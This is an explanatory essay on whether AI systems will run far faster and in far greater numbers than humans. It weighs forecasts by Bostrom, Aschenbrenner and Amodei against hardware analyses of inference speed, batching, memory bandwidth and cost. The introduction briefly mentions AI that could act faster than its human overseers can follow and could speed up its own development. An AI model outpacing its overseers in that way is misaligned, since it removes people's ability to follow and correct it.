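# Whether AI Systems Will Be Much Faster and More Numerous Than Humans

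## The claim, its parts and the terms needed to test it

Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that it will think much faster than people and that, because software is easy to copy, millions of systems will run at the same time. If both happen, research that would take a profession ten years might take one. Forecasters use this assumption to argue that AI could speed up its own development, replace large numbers of workers soon after it matches them, or act faster than its human overseers can follow. The assumption combines several claims about computer hardware, software and the organisation of work, and some of these could be true without the others.

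### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his idea of a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. Bostrom also describes a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice.

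A mind running at ten times human speed finishes any purely mental task in a tenth of the time, even when each step depends on the one before. Ten minds at human speed can match that only if the task splits into ten parts that they can work on at the same time.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom gives an extreme illustration of speed. He imagines an emulation (a brain running as software) at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In the passage, Bostrom explores what such speeds would mean but gives no reason to expect either multiplier.

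*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, estimates how many AI workers future chips could run. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work of an AI researcher.) Aschenbrenner, who had recently left the AI company OpenAI, expected that the chips of about 2027 could run perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", and soon afterwards could run them at ten times human speed or more. Not long after that, he expected 100 million automated researchers working at a hundred times human speed, because they would first work on making themselves faster. That would equal the labour of ten billion people, more than are alive. Aschenbrenner adds that the exact numbers matter little beyond showing that the idea is plausible.

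Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar claim that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of instances, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and acknowledged that slow software or the physical world might limit them. He based the speed range on the AI models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. His estimate therefore assumes only that much stronger models will match that speed.

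In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and put the imaginary country's population at 50 million for the sake of argument. He writes in a single sentence that AI systems operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each of ours. The smaller figure may allow for time spent waiting for responses from the outside world, but he does not explain the difference.

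Other authors stress how numerous AI systems could be. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human ones (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

The claim has since moved into the mainstream of the field. In September 2026 Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer scientists have long theorised about AI systems that would design their successors and "outnumber, outpace, and outperform humans". They trace the idea to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their own estimate depends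 heavily on two conditions. If AI reaches expert level at AI research and then costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

### Tokens, passes and chips

The AI systems behind these forecasts are mostly large language models, which read and write text in word-pieces called tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word. The model's learning is stored in billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. To write, the model runs the text so far through all its layers, which combine it with the weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. This run is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

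In ordinary generation, each pass yields one token per request, and the next pass cannot start until that token is available. When the model reads a document, all the words are there from the start, so it can process many of them in the same pass. This is why the AI in Amodei's example reads a page so much faster than it writes one.

Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations hardware does per second. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for a given token, which in many models are only some of the total. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, applied this rule to GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. It guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters,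 which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

Training sets a model's weights by running the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting them. Inference is running the trained model. The same chips can largely do both, which is why Amodei expects the machines that trained a model to be able to run millions of instances of it afterwards. From here on, a copy means one running instance working on its own task.

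Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip launched in 2022) with the same processing performance. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2025 and used around 480,000 of them for inference.

### Fast copies and busy fleets

"Speed" can mean two rates. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy produces in sequence. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a chip or fleet produces across all its copies.

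A baker's oven shows how different throughput and latency can be. If it bakes 200 loaves in 40 minutes, the bakery produces a loaf every 12 seconds on average, but a customer who orders one fresh loaf must wait at least 40 minutes. A second oven would double the bakery's output without shortening that wait.

Before a chip can do the arithmetic of a forward pass, it has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move each second between memory and its arithmetic units, limits how quickly it can do this. AI companies use batching, which means serving many copies of the model in the same pass so that they share one reading of the weights. Batching greatly increases throughput, but it doesn't make any single copy faster, and with a large batch each copy usually runs somewhat slower.

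A large total output is therefore weak evidence of how fast each copy runs. Epoch AI's median estimate was that GPT-5 generated 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 220 million a second. That could be 2.2 million copies each writing 100 tokens a second, or 22 million each writing 10.

The term "human-equivalent" has the same ambiguity. One human-equivalent is the amount of AI running needed to do what one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. A count of human-equivalents measures total work, so a hundred million could mean a hundred million copies at human speed or a million copies at a hundred times that speed. Aschenbrenner mentions roughly the second arrangement as another way to use his hardware. A reader who takes the 100 million as the number of copies and then multiplies by each copy's speed may count the speed twice.

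### How many people, and which ones

A little over 8 billion people are alive. About 3.5 billion of them work, and roughly 1 billion are knowledge workers, who work mainly with information, though that estimate depends on which jobs are counted. A full-time worker works around eight hours a day and 2,000 hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a copy of an AI system that runs without stopping works more than four times as long.

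Forecasters count those extra hours differently. Aschenbrenner divides AI tokens per hour by the tokens a person thinks in an hour, so each of his human-equivalents works day and night. Epoch AI divides AI tokens per day by the tokens a person thinks in an eight-hour workday. One copy running around the clock at human pace therefore counts as one human-equivalent under Aschenbrenner's method and three under Epoch AI's.

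Whether AI workers would outnumber people depends on which people are counted. Aschenbrenner's 100 million AI workers would equal a tenth of the world's knowledge workers and little more than one per cent of its population. But they would outnumber the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, not all of them researchers, by 10,000 to one. Humans would become a small minority in AI research long before they did in the wider economy, which helps explain why the most confident versions of the claim concern AI research.

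### Faster than which human?

The meaning of "ten times human speed" depends on how fast humans think, and there is no standard figure for that. Aschenbrenner assumes that people think at 100 tokens, or 75 words, a minute. This is a rough guess, for which he asks readers to consider their own internal monologue. Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Tom Davidson counted copies of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4 by assuming that each produced ten words a second.

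The table below applies these rates, along with typical speeds for talking and silent reading, to a model that writes 100 tokens a second.

| Human baseline | Tokens a second | Speed of the model relative to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 60 times |
| Talking: about 150 words a minute | 3.3 | 30 times |
| Silent reading: about 240 words a minute | 5.3 | 19 times |
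| Epoch AI: 380 words a minute | 8.4 | 12 times |
| Davidson: 10 words a second | 13.3 | 7.5 times |

The machine is the same in every row, but its speed relative to a human varies by a factor of eight depending on the baseline. The choice of baseline has already affected published figures. Aschenbrenner describes GPT-4 at its release as running at about five times human speed. On his baseline that is 500 tokens, or 375 words, a minute, which is almost exactly human speed on Epoch AI's baseline.

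Information throughput may be a more fundamental measure of human speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn attention to a California Institute of Technology paper that puts it at about 10 bits a second. English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so this is around two words a second, between Aschenbrenner's guess and ordinary speech. The figure lends some support to the slower baselines, but it measures only a person's output, and much of a mathematician's or a mechanic's thinking never becomes words.

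A model's token also doesn't represent the same amount of work as a person's. Some analysts therefore estimate directly how many tokens an AI needs to do what a person does in eight hours, rather than converting from words per minute. Chan and colleagues use a central estimate of 500,000 tokens for a day of AI research and allow for a factor of ten in either direction. Their central estimate is twice the figure Epoch AI gets from words per minute.

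The other common measure is the brain's computation. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. His main range ran from 10^13 to 10^17, and he did not rule out much higher figures. An H100 chip peaks at around 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. It therefore matches one brain by the central estimate, and anywhere from a hundredth of a brain to a hundred brains across the main range. Epoch AI uses the 10^15 figure in a comparison and calls the result highly uncertain. The estimate also covers only the amount of computation, not its pace, because two machines with equal FLOP/s can take very different times to finish a chain of dependent steps.

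### The premises

Plentiful chips could make AI systems numerous even if each copy runs slowly. AI systems could also be fast but scarce, if the first highly capable ones each need a roomful of hardware. For humans to be both slow and rare by comparison, all of the following must be true.

1. One copy of a capable model produces its thoughts many times faster than a person does. An older argument for this sets neurons, which fire up to about a hundred times a second, against chips that tick a billion times, a comparison that *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls misleading.

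2. That speed shortens the whole task. It may not, if the AI has to wait for a program to run or redo failed work, or if it needs far more tokens than a person would. Inference scaling, which means getting better results by letting a model use more computation on each task, can use up part of the time saved.

3. Each chip can run enough copies to make the total large.

4. A copy costs less to run than a person costs to employ, including at the moment when AI first becomes good enough to do the job.

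5. Manufacturers can supply enough chips, and keep increasing the supply, for AI workers to become numerous next to whichever human group matters.

6. Future AI will resemble today's language models closely enough for today's speeds and costs to carry over. Amodei thinks a resemblance likely but allows for a different architecture, or for several models working together.

7. Extra workers and extra speed raise output. Amodei's comparison is an air force that is short of planes, where hiring more pilots does not help. The loss can also come from the workers themselves, a parallelisation penalty in which doubling their number less than doubles what they produce. Chan and colleagues expect some of this in AI research, since automated researchers may duplicate one another's efforts, compete for the computing power that experiments need, and wait for training runs that can last three months or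 more.

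## Whether fast chips mean fast thinking

The older argument for fast machine minds is based on comparing neurons with transistors, the switches inside a chip. If thinking consists of many small steps, and a machine takes each step millions of times faster, it should think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

### Neurons and transistors

Bostrom compares the speeds of neurons and microprocessors in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 firings a second and a microprocessor's at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second.

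Because neurons are slow, anything a brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by using billions of neurons at once, which suits recognising patterns but not long calculations in which each step needs the previous result. Bostrom expects that a mind good at both could do many tasks far more efficiently, but he doesn't claim in this passage that it would think ten million times faster.

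In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a transistor that switches a billion times a second with a neuron that fires a hundred times a second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one firing, the transistor could do the work of a million firings a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They infer that existing hardware could support human-quality thinking at 10,000 times human speed.

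Yudkowsky and Soares defend the figure of 1,000, which counts operations in sequence, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement. They imagine hundreds of transistors that together represent the strength of a neuron's signal, and suppose that these have to change state 1,000 times in a row to capture everything that affects the signal on its way. An estimate that one firing involves millions of transistor operations in total would not refute this, since most of those could happen in parallel. But the 1,000 covers only passing on the signal, not determining whether the neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for that second task, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence. They present the result as a point about what is possible in principle.

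Such ratios depend on which firing rate is used. AI Impacts, a project that researches questions about the future of AI, estimates that an average human neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times a second. Using that figure instead of Bostrom's peak rate raises his ratio from ten million to between one and twenty billion. The speed of human thought is the same in both calculations, so the ratio can't be a measure of it.

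### From clock ticks to tokens

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, made a more detailed objection in a January 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A chip's clock is a signal that ticks about a billion times a second and synchronizes its circuits. Erdil argues that a single tick is far too short for any useful part of a language model's work.

His example is the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Reading from the closest level of its memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. Setting up each calculation adds delay. As a result, the A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or over 6,000 ticks, for any matrix multiplication, the operation that combines a layer's inputs with its weights. A multiplication large enough to use most of the chip's arithmetic capacity takes roughly 100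 microseconds or more.

A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen one after the other. Erdil's calculation is therefore:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds a token, or 50 tokens a second.

The A100's clock ticks about 28 million times for each token, and the model produces tokens more slowly than a neuron can fire. Erdil describes 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed, but it is about nine times the usual rate for silent reading.

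Erdil then asks how fast a brain could run a language model. He assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and that a forward pass of a leading model of the time took 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP. At those figures, a brain could process 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second on 20 watts of power, while an H100 draws 700. He concludes that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He would rather compare total computation, which is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s for 8 billion brains.

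### Two problems with the objection

The 20 milliseconds depends on how efficiently the operator wants to use the chips. An operator who cared only about speed could split each multiplication across many chips. Jacob Steinhardt worked out how far this could go in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022). In one of his examples, a single A100 takes 25 microseconds to multiply a 4,096-by-4,096 grid of weights by a batch of 256 inputs. Four A100s, each holding a quarter of the grid, take about 6 microseconds.

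For larger models, Steinhardt considers splitting the work over 512 to 2,048 chips, and estimates that each multiplication would take 4 to 5 microseconds. Chinchilla, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, performs 160 of these in sequence, so a forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. That is nearly 30 times faster than Erdil's figure for the same type of chip. Steinhardt also derives that running the chips at half the efficiency makes the pass four times as fast, and running them at a third makes it nine times as fast. This holds until memory and network delays become the main limit on speed.

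Those delays may matter more than he allowed for. Erdil's later model, in Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025), includes a fixed delay whenever chips combine their partial results. On a machine with several H100s, one common method of combining them takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. If each of 200 multiplications needed one such exchange, the exchanges alone would take 6 milliseconds. Epoch AI finds that network delay and memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, limit fast generation. Both depend on chips, cables and software that engineers can change, so neither calculation gives a physical limit.

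Erdil's comparison with the brain has a different problem, because his 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second is a throughput. Suppose someone rewired a brain to run the same language model, and each of the 200 multiplications took only as long as the gap between two firings. At Bostrom's peak rate that gap is 5 milliseconds, so a forward pass would take a full second. The brain might reach Erdil's total by working on thousands of texts at once, but each text would grow by one token a second. The chips in his first calculation would generate each text fifty times as fast.

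The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is also less certain for a brain than for a chip. One commenter on Erdil's post pointed out that a chip's rating describes the arithmetic it can do for a user, whereas the brain's figure estimates the arithmetic needed to imitate its internal processes. A more efficient program might produce the same thoughts with less arithmetic. Carlsmith adds, in a report for Open Philanthropy, that a computer would need enough memory and memory bandwidth, as well as FLOP/s, to match a brain.

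In the discussion, Erdil gave a better reason for looking at total computation. A program can produce random tokens extremely quickly, but better tokens generally take longer. GPT-4 was slower per token than its predecessor GPT-3.5, but he thought it was fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on difficult tasks. A pocket calculator would think faster than either if speed were the only measure. This is a good reason to expect developers to trade some of their hardware's potential speed for quality, but it doesn't show that they have to.

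### A circuit for every connection

The most ambitious reply came from a commenter who works on AI chips. A brain has separate physical hardware for each connection between neurons, and the commenter estimated that it runs at about 1,000 steps a second. Ordinary chips reuse the same circuits for different weights. An H100 has roughly 560,000 circuits, each of which can multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon to give every weight its own circuit. The commenter estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

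That estimate partly depends on a faster clock than the H100's. In a worked example, the commenter allowed ten ticks per layer and found that a millionfold speed-up required 10 billion ticks a second. At the H100's 1.8 billion, the same design would be about 175,000 times faster than the brain.

Erdil replied that a machine with so many circuits would be too large for signals to cross it quickly. He considered 10^15 circuits, several times the number of connections in a human brain. With H100 technology they would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock that had to reach the whole machine on every tick could tick only about 300,000 times a second. That is 300 times the brain's rate, far short of a million times. By the same reasoning, the limit is much looser for the 175-billion-weight model, whose circuits would cover about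 310 square metres and allow about 17 million ticks a second.

However, the machine doesn't need a single clock. The commenter proposed about 10,000 separate chips connected by optical links, with each group of chips handling one layer. Every chip could keep its fast clock, and only messages between chips would take longer. Erdil replied that each token would still have to wait for those messages.

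If Erdil's two square kilometres were split equally among 100 layers, each would be about 140 metres across. A signal crossing every layer once at the speed of light would take roughly 47 microseconds, which would limit the machine to about 21,000 tokens a second. Stacking the chips in three dimensions would shorten the distances, while less direct routes would lengthen them.

Bostrom's figures show the same trade-off between size and speed. Designers can use faster signals to make a mind larger or quicker, but they can't get the full benefit of both. Bostrom calculates how large a system can be if a signal must cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. The limit is about a tenth of a cubic metre with nerve fibres and about the size of a dwarf planet with optical signals. But a round trip across a machine that large would still take 10 milliseconds, which is longer than the shortest gap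 between a neuron's firings.

Small machines with dedicated circuits already exist. The Scientist's *Building a Silicon Brain* describes a chip from Heidelberg University with 384 artificial neurons and 100,000 connections, which runs about 100,000 times faster than the brain. The article contrasts it with a 2012 supercomputer simulation of more than 500 billion neurons, which shared 1.5 million processors among its neurons and ran 1,500 times slower than the brain. Both used transistors much faster than neurons. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* reports that a chip with a small language model wired into it produces 17,000 tokens a second per user, with some loss of quality.

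### Have machines always been faster?

Other replies appealed to past experience. One commenter argued that whenever an AI has been able to do a task at all, such as arithmetic, writing or making pictures, it has done it far faster than humans. Erdil answered that "far faster" covers very different amounts. A person types perhaps one word a second, and by his estimate a language model wrote about twenty. Computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people. Most of that advantage had disappeared by the time computers could write, which is the harder task.

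Erdil also offered a counterexample from chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, which ran on an IBM supercomputer, was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs on ordinary computers were weaker, and Erdil claimed that they could match the best players only with orders of magnitude more time.

Another commenter doubted this. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move, people seemed to gain more from the extra time than programs did, because they examined a few promising lines deeply. A home computer with 16 megabytes of memory might also have run out of space before it could use all the extra time. But a third commenter noted that in Erdil's example, only the machine gets extra time. The claim is then plausible, since a program that searches further usually plays better, although nobody in the discussion tested it.

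The record is also selective, because people rarely announce that a computer has mastered a game if it needs a year for each move. Erdil accepts a weaker version of the claim, in which the computation needed to match the best humans falls steeply and machines quickly go from much slower than people to much faster, but he doesn't attribute this to high serial speed.

Conversation is a more recent counterexample, because a model can write faster than a person talks and still take longer to start answering. According to *Ultra Instinct* (2025), AI voice assistants took half a second to a second to begin responding after the user stopped speaking, while people in conversation react to each other within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

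### An upper limit on speed

Physics would allow much faster models than Erdil's first calculation suggests. One commenter observed that matrix multiplication needs few steps in sequence. With enough circuits, a machine can do all the multiplications at once and then add the results in pairs. Ten thousand numbers become 5,000 sums, then 2,500, and so on, reaching a single total after about 14 rounds. A model with 200 matrix multiplications would need about 3,000 steps, which would take 3 microseconds at a billion steps a second with no delay in the wires. The commenter thought that a millionfold speed-up of human-level thought was probably feasible, but only as a long-term project.

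Another reply reached a similar conclusion by comparing heat output. A computer processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. The commenter inferred that silicon could run the brain's computations far faster, because evolution left the brain far below the limits on power. This conclusion, too, depends on someone first finding out which computations matter and how to run them on a chip.

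The table compares the estimates with Epoch AI's figure for human thought, 8.4 tokens a second.

| Assumptions | Time per token | Tokens a second | Speed relative to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil: 200 efficient multiplications | 20 milliseconds | 50 | 6 times |
| Steinhardt: 160 multiplications, each split over many chips | 0.7 milliseconds | 1,400 | 170 times |
| 100 layers over two square kilometres, counting only signal delay | 47 microseconds | 21,000 | 2,500 times |
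| 3,000 steps at a billion a second, with no signal delay | 3 microseconds | 330,000 | 40,000 times |

The speeds in the table differ by a factor of more than 6,000, yet circuits that tick about a billion times a second could produce any of them. Clock speed therefore sets an upper limit on how fast a machine could think, but estimating how fast it will think also requires knowing how many steps each thought needs, how long the machine spends moving data between steps, and how much its owner will pay to shorten the wait.

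People disagree less about how fast AIs could eventually think than the argument over clock speeds suggests. Gwern points out in *llms can be faster* that no law of nature limits thought to human speed. Erdil also thinks that AIs can think faster than people, but he denies that the models of early 2024 did so, once the quality of their thinking is taken into account. He also rejects the ratio of clock speed to firing rate as a reason to expect faster thinking. Even the commenter who proposed a circuit for every connection didn't expect anyone to build the machine, because the same silicon and power would earn more in slower systems that share their hardware.

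## What limits how fast a language model can run

An otherwise idle H100 can still take 15 milliseconds to generate a token. The chip spends most of that time reading the model's weights from memory and very little on arithmetic. When several chips share the work, they also spend time passing partial results to each other.

### Generating one token

To generate a token, the software turns the previous token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through the model's layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which compares that token with saved results from all the earlier ones (the cache), and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result. Both parts mostly multiply the list by large grids of weights.

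The weights sit in memory next to the processor because they are too big to fit inside it. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of shared fast memory on the processor itself. A single layer of Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, takes up 1.75 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI. By the time the chip reaches the last layer it no longer holds the first one, so it has to read all the active weights again for the next token. That sets a minimum:

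time per token ≥ (bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth) + time spent communicating between chips

Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters, each stored in one byte. To generate each token, the chip has to read all 50 gigabytes of them from memory. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes about 15 milliseconds, which allows 67 tokens a second. Each token also takes 100 billion FLOP of arithmetic, which the chip can do in 0.05 milliseconds at its peak rate for one-byte numbers, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

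With eight chips, each can hold an eighth of the weights, and all eight can read at once. Reading now takes 1.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 540 tokens a second. But each chip gets only part of the result of each multiplication, and the chips have to combine these parts before the next one can start. Ege Erdil's 2025 model for Epoch AI includes four such exchanges per layer. With the fastest standard method, his formula gives about 9 microseconds for each exchange among eight H100s in one machine, less than a third of the delay of the slower method mentioned earlier. If the language model has 80 layers, its 320 exchanges take 2.9 milliseconds, longer than reading the weights. Each token then takes 4.7 milliseconds in total, which allows about 210 tokens a second.

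Adding more chips slows the model down. Sixty-four chips could read the weights in a quarter of a millisecond, but they would occupy eight machines, and by the same formula each exchange would take 24 microseconds. This would slow the model to about 125 tokens a second. Even if all 64 chips were in a single machine, the model would run slightly slower than with eight.

Steinhardt's earlier analysis, *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, mentioned this delay but left it out of the formulas. In those formulas, the time for an efficient multiplication on a well-connected cluster falls with the cube of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth alone would make the multiplication eight times as fast. Erdil includes the delay and expects a doubling to cut the time per token by 20 per cent or less when the text is short. He also finds that each model runs fastest on a particular number of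 chips, regardless of budget. That number is 24 H100s for Llama 3 70B and 48 for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters.

### Sharing the chip between copies

Batching uses the idle circuits to run many copies of the model at once. In the one-chip example, reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic for one token, so in principle 300 copies could share each reading without any of them slowing down. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, tokens would cost about $8.30 per million with one copy running and 3 cents per million with 300.

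Steinhardt's example for the A100 shows the same effect. Processing one input through a small stack of 16 multiplications takes 330 microseconds and uses half a per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Processing 256 inputs at once takes 400 microseconds.

Real services save much less, because copies share the weights but each has its own cache, which grows with the length of its text. Epoch AI calculates this effect for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. A copy with 100,000 tokens of text behind it has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for every new token. When more than seven such copies share a batch, the chips spend longer reading caches than weights. Reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour, and a larger batch doesn't reduce that cost. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses its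 cache to about a sixth of that size.

Models that use only some of their weights for each token have to read more of them as the batch grows. Their feed-forward layers consist of many "experts", and different tokens use different ones. If each token uses a random sixteenth of the experts, one copy reads a sixteenth of the expert weights, but a batch of 16 reads about 64 per cent of them, and a batch of 64 reads nearly all. The 50 gigabytes in the example would therefore be far too low for a busy server running such a model, though right for a lone copy. Larger batches also require sending more data between chips.

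*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on Nvidia's A800 chips in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. If the requests had shared all the costs equally, the cost per token would have fallen by a factor of six. Because the test started at 8 requests, it missed the steepest savings, which come when a nearly empty server receives its first few extra requests.

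### The price of speed

An operator can make each copy faster by putting fewer copies in a batch or by spreading the model over more chips. Both raise the cost of a token. The table shows two points on this trade-off between speed and cost for each of four language models, calculated with the detailed version of Erdil's model for Epoch AI. The first is a compromise between the two, and the second is the highest speed that H100s could reach. Costs cover only chip rental at $2 an hour. The last column divides the rent by the output of a single copy running alone on all the chips.

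| Model | Compromise speed (tokens a second) | Cost per million tokens | Top speed (tokens a second) | Cost per million for one copy at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 | $71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 | $36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 | $220 |
| GPT-4, as outside analysts described it | 61 | $4.53 | 106 | $2,400 |

Doubling the speed of Llama 3.1 405B multiplies the cost by more than 160. In practice, an operator would fit a few more copies into the batch and give up a little speed, so the cost would rise less steeply, but the curve of cost against speed would have the same overall shape. The curve is flat at low speeds, because slowing down further saves nothing once the arithmetic circuits are fully busy. It then rises with speed and becomes vertical at the top speed.

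Better hardware can increase both the speed of each copy and the total output, but there is still a trade-off between them. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) considers a ten-trillion-parameter model running on chips that he expects in 2027. Each copy could generate 45 or 1,350 tokens a second, depending on the arrangement, but in the faster one the same chips would produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. This estimate assumes that the links between chips cause no delay.

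Developers pass some of this cost on to customers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the developer site devtake reported that customers of OpenAI's coding tool Codex could get 1.5 times the output speed for 2.5 times the price per token. Customers of the general service could pay 2.5 times the standard rate for priority, or half the standard rate for slower processing.

Erdil's work suggests why customers pay Codex's surcharge for speed. To match the speeds that providers offered in 2024, he had to assume that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. Such a customer would pay up to 3.4 times as much for a token that arrives 1.5 times as fast, so they would find the surcharge worth paying. The surcharge is only a rough measure of what the speed costs OpenAI, since it may include extra profit.

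OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in the summer of 2026, at up to 2.5 times standard speed, with a promised speed of more than 80 tokens a second. Fast mode costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Writing costs more because it leaves the arithmetic circuits idle much more of the time. Erdil estimated that this alone would make writing about three times as expensive as reading.

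### Reading fewer bytes, or reading less often

Engineers can speed up a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. In Erdil's model for Epoch AI, Llama 3 70B writes 83 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit weights and 122 with 4-bit weights, at a good compromise between speed and cost. The cost per token falls by two thirds over the same range. The gain is largest when quantisation lets the model fit on a single chip or machine, which avoids slow connections between them. But coarser weights eventually make the model's answers worse, and an operator who already uses four bits can remove few more.

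Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens each time its weights are read from memory. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as it does when processing a document. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the small model then drafts from there. The rule for accepting tokens gives the output the same statistical distribution as text generated by the large model alone, so quality does not suffer.

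How much this helps depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's tokens. Erdil found acceptance rates between 70 and 90 per cent for pairs of Llama models. At 80 per cent, a draft of four tokens yields about three tokens per pass of the large model. If each step of the small model takes a tenth as long as that pass, the text appears about twice as fast. Lengthening the draft helps progressively less, because an early rejection wastes every token after it. At 80 per cent, the average cannot exceed five tokens per pass, however long the draft. Erdil calculates that the method speeds up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raises the cost by about 12 per cent. Checking drafts also takes extra arithmetic, which adds almost no time on an idle chip but slows down one with a full batch.

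Diffusion language models start with a block of blanks or random tokens and improve all the positions together over several passes, instead of writing strictly from left to right. A model that fills a block of 256 tokens in 32 passes averages eight tokens a pass. However, when the model fills in several tokens in the same pass, it can't base one on another, so fewer passes tend to produce more mistakes. The model can fill in fewer tokens at once in a long calculation where each line depends on the one before. Every pass also processes the whole block, which takes arithmetic that a busy server could have used to run other copies of the model.

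### Keeping the weights on the chip

Groq, a chip company, tried to avoid slow reads from outside memory by building processors that hold weights in the kind of fast memory other chips use for small temporary stores. Each processor can read up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times as much as an H100, but holds only about 230 megabytes, so the 50-gigabyte model in the earlier example would need more than 200 of them. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. This is close to the result of Erdil's simplified formula, in which top speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, since the cube root of 24 is about 2.9.

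Cerebras goes further with much larger chips. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, or wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves most of the wafer in one piece, so signals between the wafer's 900,000 small processors stay on the silicon. In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, a system of three wafers that each hold 44 gigabytes of data and can read it at 43,200 terabytes a second.

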